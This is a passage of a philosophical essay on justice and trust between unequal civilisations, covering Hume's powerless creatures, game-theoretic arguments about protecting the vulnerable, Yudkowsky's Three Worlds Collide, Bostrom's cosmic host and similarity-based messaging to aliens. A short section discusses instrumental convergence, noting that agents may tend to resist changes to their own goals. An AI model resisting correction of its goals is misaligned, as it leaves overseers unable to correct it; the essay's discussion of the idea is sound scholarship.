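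Creatures with no part in making the rules might still benefit from them. Baier notes that children don't make laws, but the laws adults agree on can give children rights. She reads Hume charitably as meaning only that the creatures could not depend on such protection.

### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers place Hume in a tradition called justice as mutual advantage. On this view, justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because each of them gains. Lina Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as Mutual Advantage"), illustrates the intuition with people who grow tomatoes together. If someone else asks for some, sharing would be generous, but justice does not require it.

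Some people can contribute little or nothing, including infants and people with severe disabilities from birth. Under a theory of justice in which only contributors have claims, these people have none. Critics conclude that such a theory is not about justice, an argument known as the vulnerability objection. Some defenders of the theory accept the result. David Gauthier, in a 1986 passage that Sugden quotes, placed animals and the "congenitally handicapped" beyond "the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

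Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) points out that people can be vulnerable in this sense because they produce nothing or because they pose no threat. Refraining from theft and murder is also a contribution, but it is worth nothing from someone who could do no harm. Hume's creatures are vulnerable because they are harmless, so even if they grew food, we could take it without asking.

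Scholars dispute whether Hume belongs in this tradition. Hope (2010) denies that he built mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice. Ian Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that for Hume a convention is just if it solves an important shared problem in a way people would approve of from a general point of view, which sets aside their own interests. From that point of view, we might well object to a rule that let us rob the creatures. Hume nevertheless puts them outside justice in the *Enquiry*.

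### The Provider-Recipient Game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to answer the vulnerability objection without giving up mutual advantage. In *The circumstances of justice* (2006), he had already criticised the usual list of circumstances because a prisoner's dilemma can satisfy all of them even though there is no justice between the players. He proposed instead that justice needs a situation with several stable ways of getting along, and common knowledge that everyone is following one in which nobody gets all they could have. These conditions do not include equal strength.

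Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argued that the theory does not need a "contribution requirement", the assumption that only those who can and do contribute have a claim to a share. He used what he calls the Provider-Recipient Game to show that self-interested people could live by a more generous rule.

In the game Eriksson describes, players meet in pairs, with a new partner each round and no fixed last round. One player, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to share with the other, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, leaving both players with nothing. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider is free to keep everything. Chance assigns the roles, and players are sometimes providers and sometimes recipients of either kind.

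Inactive recipients can't punish a greedy provider, so the other players do it for them. A player is innocent until it offers an innocent recipient less than half, and guilty from then on. Providers share equally with innocent recipients and give guilty ones nothing. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one. A permanently helpless player never provides, so it can never become guilty.

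A small version with six civilisations shows how the punishment works. Five are strong and always active, and one is permanently helpless. Each round, they form three random pairs. When two strong civilisations meet, chance decides which one provides the good, but a strong one that meets the helpless one always provides it. The good is worth 2, so if everyone follows the rule, each civilisation gets 1 in every round, whatever its role.

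Suppose a strong civilisation meets the helpless one and keeps the whole good. It gains 1, because it gets 2 instead of 1. But it is now guilty, so the other strong civilisations give it nothing and reject everything it offers. It can still get 2 whenever it meets the helpless one again, but that happens in only one round in five, so it averages 0.4 a round. It would have averaged 1 by sharing, so it loses 0.6 on average in every later round.

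Whether those losses outweigh the gain depends on how much the civilisation cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next round. The later losses are worth 0.6δ + 0.6δ² + 0.6δ³ and so on, which adds up to 0.6δ / (1 − δ). Refusing stops paying when this total reaches 1:

0.6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 0.625

A civilisation that values the next round at least 62.5% as much as the present one therefore does best by sharing with a neighbour that can neither help nor hurt it, as long as the others follow the rule.

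The punishment is weak when a guilty provider makes a generous offer, because the recipient loses by refusing it, whereas a provider gains by giving a guilty partner nothing. Under the rule as Eriksson describes it, only stingy providers become guilty, so a self-interested recipient would accept the offer. If accepting also made the recipient guilty, an offer of half the good would bring it 1 now but reduce its payoff by 0.6 in every later round, so it would refuse under the same condition as before.

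### Possible, probable or guaranteed

How much the game proves depends on the objection. Chad Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three. The first is that mutual advantage could never protect the vulnerable. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf has supplied it. The second is that mutual advantage does not guarantee their protection. This is true, so defenders of the theory have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third is that a system of mutual advantage would probably not protect the vulnerable. Van Schoelandt regards this as a subject for further research into what makes their inclusion more or less likely.

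Eriksson gives a reason to think it unlikely: self-interested contributors would do better to leave out the permanently helpless. In the example with six civilisations, the three providers produce goods worth 6 in every round, which is 1 each if all six share them but 1.2 each if only the five strong ones do. The five could adopt a rule that punished greed only towards one another. This rule would also be easier to keep up, because a guilty civilisation would lose 0.8 a round instead of 0.6, and cheating would stop being worthwhile once δ reached about 0.56.

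Vanderschraaf has a partial answer. In his version everyone is inactive, or helpless, some of the time, so a rule of sharing with everyone works as insurance. He considers a player that meets only inactive recipients whenever it provides, and so gives more than most. Even that player does better under this rule than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, if it is itself inactive more than about 29% of the time. Eriksson replies that the players would do better still if they insured the temporarily helpless and left out those who will never recover. To do this they only have to tell the two groups apart, and with severe disabilities people usually can.

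Eriksson adds that the right punishments can make almost any behaviour stable. Vanderschraaf must therefore explain why self-interested players would set up punishments to benefit people who give them nothing. If the reason is that excluding the helpless would be unjust, he has brought in a moral premise that a theory of mutual advantage was supposed to do without.

Sugden accepts that the practice could be stable but denies that it is mutually advantageous. His similar game is based on British workers who, before the welfare state, took up collections for sick colleagues. A worker who refused to contribute lost "good standing", and with it any claim to help, until he contributed again. The group could decide that members who can never contribute always have good standing, and the practice would survive if there weren't too many of them. But no self-interested worker would have made that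 agreement with them in the first place. The others might include them because people tend to stretch a rule beyond the cases it began with, or because it would be inhumane not to.

In Hume's terms, the workers would then have a duty of humanity towards their disabled colleagues, and Sugden thinks such duties can be as strict as those of justice. He suggests that Hume would have thought a father as strictly bound to look after his children as a debtor is to repay a loan. Eighteenth-century British law also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes.

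This makes the position of Hume's creatures look better, but it may not help a weaker civilisation. A parish had magistrates and tax collectors to enforce its duties, and there may be no equivalent between civilisations. Hume also traced duties of humanity to natural feelings such as sympathy and parental love. If humans were the weaker party, those duties would protect us only if the stronger civilisation had similar feelings and extended them to us.

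### Claims based on rationality or sentience

Many philosophers hold that a being can have claims of justice without being strong or useful. Kant held that every rational being has dignity, so others must not use that being merely as a means. Hume's creatures are rational, so on Kant's view they would have the same basic claims on us as we have on one another. Others give moral weight to sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and so would include many animals as well. In 1990, Allen Buchanan used the term "subject-centred" for theories that base justice on what individuals are like instead of what they can contribute.

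Theories of this kind avoid an odd consequence of Hume's theory. If the creatures invented a weapon that could hurt us, then on his account they would become capable of having property rights, and they would lose that capacity if we found a defence. John Rawls, whom Van Schoelandt quotes, objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Hume's account also gives a weak civilisation a reason to make itself dangerous, which could provoke the attack it fears.

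The circumstances of justice may also limit justice less than Hume believed. He thought perfectly benevolent people would have no use for justice, but David Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that justice might still apply to people without moral flaws. If he is right, people can have claims of justice even where nobody needs rules to enforce them. Creatures too weak to be worth bargaining with might have such claims too.

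A follower of Hume can answer that a moral claim is not much use if neither self-interest nor sympathy moves anyone to respect it. This doesn't refute the subject-centred view, which concerns whether the stronger civilisation would wrong the weaker one by taking its planet. But the weaker side also needs to know whether the stronger side would take it. A theory of rights can reassure the weaker side only if the stronger side accepts the theory and acts on it. Even then, the stronger side's test for who has rights might exclude the weaker side. A test of sentience would exclude intelligent beings that feel nothing, and a civilisation that took its own abilities as the standard of rationality might exclude us.

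### Several strong civilisations or only one

The Provider-Recipient Game protects the weak without relying on anyone's conscience, but only if there are several strong parties. Suppose there are *n* strong civilisations and one helpless one, with *n* odd so that everyone has a partner. A guilty civilisation meets the helpless one in one round out of *n*, so it averages 2/*n* a round, which is 1 − 2/*n* less than it would get by sharing. Refusing stops being advantageous when δ reaches *n* / (2(*n* − 1)).

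| Strong civilisations | Average per round for a civilisation that has refused | Discount factor at which refusing stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

A single supreme power meets only the helpless civilisation. It gets 2 in every round by keeping everything and 1 by sharing, so keeping everything is better for it however patient it is. This is Hume's original case, and the game gives no reason to change his conclusion about it.

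Several strong civilisations would also have to see what the others were doing. If the five in the example noticed only one refusal in ten, each would gain by refusing unless δ was at least 0.94. They would have to meet fairly often, too. Suppose a civilisation values each year at 99% of the year before. If the rounds are 50 years apart, δ is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, which is slightly too low. If they are 400 years apart, the time it takes to exchange messages with a star 200 light years away, δ falls to about 0.02. Very long-lived civilisations might be patient enough to make up for this, though nobody knows whether they would be.

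The strong civilisations must also want something from one another, or they would lose nothing when the others stopped sharing. Hume thought that completely self-sufficient beings would be incapable of justice, and that the boundaries of justice widen as separate societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage. Trade among the strong could therefore help protect a weak civilisation that had nothing to sell.

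Eriksson's objection is more serious between civilisations than within a human society. Healthy people can become disabled, and most know someone who has. But an alien civilisation with primitive technology is easy to identify, and the strong may be confident that they will never be in its position. Vanderschraaf worried that his theory might include too much, since without a contribution requirement it could extend to some nonhuman creatures. But he also expected that a human community would probably limit membership to humans, because species is such an obvious place to draw the line. A community of strong civilisations from several species couldn't limit membership to one species, but it could exclude civilisations below some level of technology.

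Strong civilisations would have more reason to include the weak in their rules if they were unsure of keeping their lead. In Liu's novel, the possibility of a technological explosion gives a strong civilisation a reason to destroy a weak one before it catches up. It also gives every strong civilisation a reason to want a rule that protects whoever falls behind. Which reason is stronger depends largely on whether a civilisation could count on the others to enforce the rule after the order of strength changed.

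One of Hume's own examples suggests that the weak can gain rights when the strong are divided. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, and that men acting together were everywhere strong enough to keep them there. But he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men, and so come to share the rights of society. He attributed this to female charm, an explanation that now seems dated. His imagined creatures could not divide humans in this way, because he describes humans as acting towards them as a single body. A weak civilisation among several strong ones might be able to win one of them over, especially if the strong ones were rivals.

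## Shared values: "Three Worlds Collide" and the idea of cosmic norms

Hume's creatures could rely only on the kindness of beings who might take everything they had. A weaker civilisation would seem safer if the stronger one cared about the same things. Baier thought such shared concern was the best reason for trusting someone to look after what one cares about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explored this hope in a novella, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). He wrote it to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics", which tries to explain morality without supposing anything beyond the natural world. In the story, three peaceful civilisations meet. All have some sense of fairness, but each finds another's way of life intolerable.

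### Three species at a dying star

A human ship investigating an exploded star finds an alien ship already there. The aliens leave their shields down and send a huge archive of their texts and images. The human commander, Akon, leaves his own shields down in return, reasoning that any species able to colonise space must understand the prisoner's dilemma. His pilot objects that the humans could break any shield the aliens put up, so the aliens lose nothing by lowering theirs, and a hostile crew could make the same gesture.

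The archive shows that the aliens eat their own children. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, explains how the custom evolved. The ancestors of these "Babyeaters" had hundreds of young at a time and kept them in a shared tribal pen. There was never enough food for all the young, so more of them did well if the adults ate most of them. A parent who secretly spared its own young would have gained while harming the others' chances, and the tribes punished parents who tried. The emotions that enforced this rule later came to support honour and friendship too. The Babyeaters' word for "good" means to eat children, and they write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy".

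The children can talk, and they scream and try to escape. But the adults have had no wars for centuries, and they practise science and write fiction. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), calls their civilisation "undeniably moral" and notes that the human crew struggle to explain why baby-eating is wrong.

Then a third ship arrives. Its crew, the Superhappies, store genes and thoughts in the same chemical system, so they exchange thoughts during sex and feel one another's pleasure and pain. They have abolished suffering, crime and war among themselves, and they don't lie. They think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and their ship is growing by 2% an hour, fast enough to split in two every 35 hours. The humans can't fight or outrun them.

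Humans and Superhappies both want to rescue the Babyeaters' children. The human officers have already discussed exterminating the adults, imprisoning them, or altering the children so they won't grow up wanting to eat their own. But the Superhappies are also horrified by humans, who let a child with a broken finger feel pain. The Babyeaters send the humans a long poem urging them to eat their own children.

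### The compromise and the two endings

The Superhappies propose that all three species change until each can accept the others, with compensation for every change.

| Species | What it would give up | What it would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become conscious only after the adults have eaten most of them |
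| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious; the Superhappies' way of sharing minds |
| Superhappies | Their taste for simple pleasures | Eating infants as humans would; humour, more complex pleasures, and art that humans enjoy |

The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies decide to change them by force. Akon is inclined to accept for humanity because he thinks the Superhappies have tried as hard as they can to be fair. The Superhappies then ask him whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship. When he says no, they destroy it, explaining that they had promised it nothing.

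Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "normal" one, humanity submits. A quarter of the ship's crew and many people on Earth kill themselves first, often along with their children, and they hide this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop them. The Superhappies keep their side of the bargain promptly, and their ships, which humans had found hideous, are already beautiful when they come for Akon. He is terrified when they arrive, but the ending says he lives happily ever after.

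In the "true" ending, an officer responsible for the crew's sanity knocks Akon out, because Akon would have kept his word. The crew return to Huygens, the colony that connects the meeting place to Earth, and blow up its star. Most of the colony's fifteen billion people die, but the Superhappies can no longer reach the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky had told his readers that this would become the true ending only if one of them thought of it in time. In the comments on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, a reader pointed out that destroying Huygens rather than a star at the meeting place had the advantage that the Superhappies could still reach the Babyeaters and save the children.

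In this ending, the humans rely on the Superhappies' compassion to rescue one species, and they kill billions of their own people to escape the same compassion. They judge the Superhappies' values correctly in both cases. A weaker party that knows a stronger one hates suffering can predict what the stronger one will try to stop, which may include much that the weaker party wants to keep.

### Values made common by alteration

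Many readers preferred the normal ending. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, on the fan wiki All The Tropes, suggests that Yudkowsky meant to warn against a life of mere pleasure, but spoiled the warning by giving the Superhappies friends, curiosity and new discoveries. Their life is closer to that of a satisfied Archimedes than a satisfied pig, which makes it much harder to prefer being a dissatisfied Socrates.

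After the alteration, the three species would also have strong grounds for trust. Each would want the others to be happy, and none would be shocked to learn what the others relied on, so the relationship would pass Baier's test. But the test covers only the relationship as it stands, not whether one side altered the other so that it would approve. The Superhappies could have produced the same approval after almost any alteration, so the approval is no evidence that the humans had good reason to agree.

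On Pettit's account, the Superhappies dominate both of the other species. They explain themselves, listen and offer compensation, but only their own principles constrain what they do. Akon thinks they would have proposed the same terms if they had been weaker, and he admits that humans hadn't thought of compensating the Babyeaters. The Superhappies are unusually fair, but the humans still have no power to refuse them.

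Their compensation is also less generous than it looks. Suppose that, by human standards, being left alone is worth 0, alteration without compensation is worth −10, and the promised art and jokes are worth 3. Accepting the deal leaves humans at −7, so they should accept if the Superhappies will alter them anyway, but they would refuse if they could walk away. A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide* called the terms "preposterously one-sided" because the other species care a great deal about staying who they are and hardly at all about Superhappy art.

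Another reader proposed that the Superhappies switch off human pain by default and let people switch it back on. The Superhappies object that children suffer without having accepted any philosophy that justifies it. The proposal would meet that objection and leave adults to decide for themselves. If a milder change would address the stronger side's stated objection, that side needs another reason to insist on a bigger one.

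Shared values also come too late to support the trust that the weaker side needs. The humans have to decide whether to submit before they share the Superhappies' values. They must believe that the procedure will do what the Superhappies have described, and that the Superhappies will change themselves as well. Their grounds for believing this are the Superhappies' honesty and record. If those grounds justify letting the Superhappies alter human minds, they would also justify trusting a promise to leave humanity alone.

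The new values might not last, either. A reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that pulled them in the same direction. If their values start at 0 on a line and they compromise halfway with each newcomer at 1, they move to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. An early partner that trusted them because they had compromised with it would soon find their values far from its own again.

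### Whether advanced civilisations would agree anyway

If advanced civilisations came to share values on their own, none would need to alter the others. One argument that they would starts from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Civilisations that investigate the world for long enough should agree about prime numbers and the periodic table. If there are moral facts too, they might come to agree about those.

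This would protect a weaker civilisation only if very different minds could discover the moral facts and would act on them. A civilisation could learn that it ought not to take our planet and take it anyway. The true morality would also have to favour leaving us alone. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and a stronger civilisation can get a thousand times as much happiness as we can out of the same sunlight. Then it ought to take the sunlight. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call minds that benefit so much more than we do from the same resources "super-beneficiaries".

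Yudkowsky's story suggests a different picture of morality. One of the officers tells Akon that the Babyeaters are answering a different question from the human one, about what leads to eating babies rather than what is right, and that they could learn everything about human morality without being moved by it. Their poem claims to argue from universal principles that a species that has many young and eats most of them will evolve faster, and so survive longer. Yet the Babyeaters have never bred thousands of young instead of hundreds, though they easily could and would evolve faster still. They use a supposedly universal argument to defend something they already wanted to do. A stronger civilisation that was sure it had found the moral truth might be making the same mistake.

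Another argument is that warlike civilisations may destroy themselves before they can cross between stars, so the ones we might meet would mostly be peaceful. Akon reasons like this when he learns that a single ship can blow up a star. He infers that the aliens knew this all along and managed not to destroy themselves.

However, selection of this kind rewards peace at home. Suppose a third of young civilisations are peaceful towards everyone, a third are peaceful among themselves but ruthless towards strangers, and a third fight among themselves. If nine in ten of those with peace at home survive, but only one in ten of the rest, about 47% of the survivors will be peaceful towards everyone and another 47% will be ruthless towards strangers. The share of safe neighbours has risen from 33% to 47%, but in the original assurance game, holding back made sense only if a side was more than two-thirds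 sure its neighbour would too. The Babyeaters achieved world peace after a war in which those who accepted science killed everyone who didn't.

The evolution of cooperation gives some reason to expect any advanced species to have something like honesty and a sense of fairness. A species can hardly develop technology unless its members share knowledge and keep agreements, and repeated dealings reward those who return favours and punish cheats. But punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, as Eriksson objected to Vanderschraaf. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, that this can happen when a group also punishes those who fail to punish. The Babyeaters are a fictional example. Cooperation of this kind also evolves only among creatures that can help or hurt one another, so it would not extend to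 a civilisation as powerless as Hume's creatures.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and being better at finding means doesn't determine which ends to have, so a brilliant mind could devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom was writing about artificial minds, but the thesis applies to minds in general.

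The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that advanced civilisations would have different goals. Evolution might produce some goals much more often than others. But the thesis does mean that a weaker civilisation can't infer that a stronger one is benevolent from its intelligence.

Bostrom did expect one sort of convergence. Agents with very different final goals may pursue the same intermediate ones, because an agent will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goals and acquires resources. This would make them more dangerous to each other. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the idea on imaginary agents with randomly chosen desires and found only weak tendencies, including one to avoid choices that would change their desires. If that is right, the Superhappies' readiness to rewrite themselves is unusual, and most species would have some reason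 to resist their offer.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom has since suggested that advanced civilisations might agree on norms even so. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose wishes and agreements have the most influence over the universe as a whole. He gives several reasons to think that one may exist. In a very large or infinite universe, other advanced civilisations are likely. We might also be living in a computer simulation run by someone with great power over us. And many religions hold that powerful supernatural beings exist.

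Bostrom allows that the host's members might be at odds with one another, but he thinks they may have enough in common to settle on norms. Neighbours could negotiate these directly. Civilisations too far apart to communicate might still arrive at the same policies if they reasoned in similar ways and took that similarity into account.

It would then be prudent for newcomers to respect the norms, to avoid offending the powerful. It may also be right for them to fit in with a society that was there first, as a considerate person does when moving to a new country. Bostrom, whose own concern is artificial intelligence, argues that anyone who builds a superintelligent machine should want it to be a good cosmic citizen, and that insisting on human norms everywhere would be arrogant.

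The proposal requires advanced civilisations to be rational in some sense we would recognise, to be able to coordinate, and to care what happens in places they don't control. Their preferences must give others a reason to act, and newcomers must be able to discover those preferences. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bostrom claims only that such norms may exist, and a one-in-three chance would be enough to justify some caution.

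The assumption about caring is the most doubtful. Advanced civilisations might be indifferent to distant events, or might hide, as in Liu's dark forest. They might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Some might leave others alone on principle. A defender of the cosmic host can reply that a few exceptions are enough, because if most civilisations stay at home, those that want influence will have the most of it and will set the norms.

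This reply preserves the idea of a host but makes the host less reassuring, because its members would tend to be civilisations that want to shape what others do. The Superhappies fit that description very well. If they dominated our part of the universe, the local norms might require us to eat infants, and it would be prudent to obey. But a rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is a command, and following it out of fear would be reliance at best, rather than trust. A norm that supported trust would have to restrain the strong as well. The host's members might well adopt such rules for dealing with one another, but a newcomer still wouldn't know whether the rules would cover it.

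### The same values and compatible values

Even complete agreement on values might not bring peace, because both sides may want something that only one can have. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant recalled that King Francis I of France pledged to want whatever his rival, the Emperor Charles V, wanted, when both wanted Milan.

Philosophers would call the kings' aim agent-relative, because what it requires depends on who has it. Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself. Similarly, if two civilisations each want as much as possible of one star's energy, neither can gain unless the other loses. An agent-neutral aim, such as reducing the amount of pain in the universe, is the same whoever has it, so progress by one party counts as success for everyone who shares it.

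| | Compatible | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Humans and Superhappies both want to save the Babyeaters' children | Francis and Charles both want Milan |
| Different values | One species wants to compose music and another wants to study the stars | The Babyeaters want to eat their children and humans want to stop them |

A contributor to the fan wiki TV Tropes noticed that all three species in Yudkowsky's story share one basic value, that others must adopt their way of life. This shared value causes their conflict. A species content to live differently from its neighbours would have had less in common with the others and been less dangerous to them.

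Agent-neutral values can also lead to conflict. Two civilisations that both want to reduce suffering may disagree about how to do it, and the stronger can act on its own opinion, like Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery purple. The weaker civilisation therefore needs the stronger one's aims to leave room for its own, and even aims it finds baffling can do that.

### Law in place of shared values

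The economist Robin Hanson took this thought further in *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post of October 2009. Many of his colleagues thought it vital that future robots have the right values. Hanson asked them to imagine having to move to another country. You would want a place where people valued your skills and sold what you needed cheaply, and where you needn't fear for your life or property. You probably wouldn't choose a country by looking up how its people answer surveys about their values.

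Hanson thought the same about robots. What they want doesn't matter much if they can get it only by trading. He also saw some disadvantages in shared tastes. People who love the same hiking trails you do will crowd them, though people who like the same food may make it easier to find in the shops.

Hanson also considered robots far more capable than humans, the case closest to a meeting between unequal civilisations. Humans would then have little to sell and, like people choosing a country to retire to, would live on what they already owned, so they would need the robots to respect their property. He thought the robots might do so if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

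His argument works only if the strong can't rob the weak without damaging a law that the strong themselves need. Suppose this law is worth 1,000 a year to the strong, because it lets them trade safely with each other, and the weaker side's property is worth 10. The strong should then expect to lose by taking the property if doing so creates more than a 1% chance that the law will break down for a year.

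That chance might be much lower than 1%, because the strong could leave the weaker side out of the law, much as Eriksson's contributors could leave out the permanently helpless. Slave societies had elaborate laws of property and contract, which protected owners from each other and treated slaves as property. For the law to protect the weak, there must be several strong parties, as in Vanderschraaf's game, able to see what the others do and willing to punish it. They must also find it hard to exclude the weak, perhaps because the parties vary in strength by degrees and any line would threaten someone who could resist. And the strong must be unable to change the law whenever it becomes inconvenient. A single supreme power has no equals to keep the peace with, so Hanson's argument gives it no reason to respect anyone's property.

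Law also works best when the parties mainly want things for themselves. Hanson admitted that people may have "meddling preferences" about how others live, but he expected peace and prosperity to matter more. In Yudkowsky's story, the meddling preferences matter most. A law that left each species to manage its own affairs would let the Babyeaters keep eating their children, and a law that protected everyone's life would forbid the practice their whole morality rests on. The three species would have to settle whether a child has rights against its own parents before they could agree on a law, and their values differ on exactly that question.

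## Similar reasoning in place of shared values: messages to unknown minds

The three species in Yudkowsky's story disagreed too deeply to settle on a common law, but the human commander expected any spacefaring species to understand the prisoner's dilemma. Civilisations with incompatible values might still reason about a decision in similar ways, and a civilisation that expects its neighbour to make the same choice it does may have a selfish reason to cooperate.

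Fischer and Avrashi (2024), in *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, apply this idea to first contact using Fischer's psychological theory of subjective expected relative similarity. The theory centres on strategic similarity, the probability that the other side will make the same choice as you, whatever its values. Each side estimates this probability separately, and the two estimates may differ.

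### When similarity makes cooperation pay

Game theorists label the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with letters. A player gets T for exploiting a partner who cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if neither does, and S for being exploited. Let *pₛ* be strategic similarity. If you cooperate, the other side matches you with probability *pₛ* and you get R; otherwise you get S. If you confront, a match gives you P and a mismatch gives you T. The average payoffs are:

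- cooperating: R*pₛ* + S(1 − *pₛ*)
- confronting: P*pₛ* + T(1 − *pₛ*)

Cooperating is better when (R − P)*pₛ* is greater than (T − S)(1 − *pₛ*), which rearranges to:

*pₛ* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 2), or about 0.71. Under standard game theory, players should confront in every prisoner's dilemma, yet many people cooperate even when they will play only once. Fischer's theory is meant to explain why, and it has predicted human choices well in several games of this kind.

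Similarity matters only in games where your best choice when the other side is certain to match you differs from your best choice when it is certain not to. A large power gap can make the same choice best in both cases. Suppose a strong civilisation gets 4 from peace, 5 from attacking a neighbour that holds back, 4.5 from attacking one that fights, and 3 from holding back under attack. Attacking is better whether the neighbour is certain to match it (4.5 against 4) or certain not to (5 against 3), so similarity doesn't affect the strong side's choice.

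### A hundred thousand encounters

Fischer and Avrashi generated 100,000 games, each with two choices per side and payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 100. Humans and aliens each estimated how similar they were to the other side, on eleven levels from 0 to 1, and every game was run with every combination of the two estimates, for a total of 12.1 million encounters. Each side took the option with the higher average payoff. Similarity mattered to both sides in about a quarter of the games, to neither in another quarter, and to only one side in the rest.

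Humans did best on average when they assumed a similarity of 0.5 and the aliens assumed a similarity of 1. In 73% of the games, no other pair of estimates gave humans a higher payoff. Fischer and Avrashi conclude that we should use messages to try to convince aliens that we will choose exactly as they do. They advise against mentioning human goals, intentions, biology, history or culture, because any detail might reveal a difference. The golden records on the Voyager probes describe human nature and achievements, which goes against this advice. Fischer and Avrashi would instead send an assortment of plain, unrelated images, each showing identical things.

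The result looks less friendly in the prisoner's dilemma. A side that assumes a similarity of 0.5 compares R + S with P + T, and it confronts because T is always greater than R and P is always greater than S. Aliens who expect a perfect match compare R with P, so they cooperate. If humans assume 0.5 and the aliens expect a perfect match, the humans get 5 and the aliens get 0. This is the best combination for humans in this game, and it requires the aliens to believe our message while we exploit them.

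The humans can also do worse with the same pair of estimates. In the original assurance game, they attack if they assume a similarity of 0.5, and get a payoff of 3 instead of the 4 they would have got from peace.

Aliens could send us such images for the same reason. Fischer and Avrashi warn that an alien message emphasising similarity might be an attempt to gain at our expense. Like declarations of peace, such pictures are poor evidence, because anyone can send them. Fischer told the science writer Kiona Smith, in *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, that the two sides should then take small risks and slowly increase them. A record of kept bargains would be much better evidence, but between stars 200 light years apart, ten exchanges would take 4,000 years.

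Unequal civilisations also have to decide which of their options count as the same choice. If one side can invade or trade and the other can flee or trade, it isn't obvious whether invading matches fleeing. The supplement to *Identifying Optimal Decision-Making Strategies and Determining Effective Messaging* gives two ways to pair the options, by correlating the two sides' payoffs or by finding the pairing that makes those payoffs most nearly equal. The methods agree in only about 70% of the games. In the rest, a similarity of 0.9 under one method is 0.1 under the other. The average results were much the same either way, but a real civilisation would be playing a single game, where the choice of method could matter.

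The averages also give every game equal weight, though some real encounters might end in extinction. Fischer and Avrashi therefore suggest cautious rules for actual policy, such as maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximin always picks confrontation, however similar the other side is.

### Correlation without influence

The formula uses one probability for both choices, so it applies only if the neighbour would probably match you whichever way you chose. Suppose a neighbour cooperates nine times in ten whatever anyone else does. It will match you 90% of the time if you cooperate but only 10% of the time if you confront. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for confronting. Someone who entered 0.9 for both choices would calculate only 1.4 for confronting and cooperate by mistake.

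Even then, the neighbour's choice may be correlated with yours because you reason alike, but your decision can't change one already made 200 light years away. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners who can each take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each also gets a million if the other leaves the thousand. The philosopher David Lewis thought both should take the thousand, because doing so can't affect the other's choice. Fischer's formula gives a threshold of 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005, for the probability that the two choose alike. Lewis calculated the same figure for the point at which theories of rational choice begin to disagree, so they disagree even when the prisoners are only slightly more likely to match than they would be by chance.

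Lewis pointed out that this is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave behind a thousand dollars that you can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, your partner's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis was a causal decision theorist, so he judged an act by what it causes. Your choice can't change whether the million is there, and taking the thousand makes you a thousand dollars richer either way. He would therefore defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

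The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in a 1983 magazine column. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) compares the choice in a prisoner's dilemma to an arithmetic problem. Two children in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither affects the other. If reason dictates an answer to the dilemma, it dictates the same answer to every rational player, so either all cooperate or all defect. Everyone prefers the first outcome, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He denied that this involved any influence between minds. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 should now expect the other child to have 39 too, even though her correction has no effect on what the other wrote.

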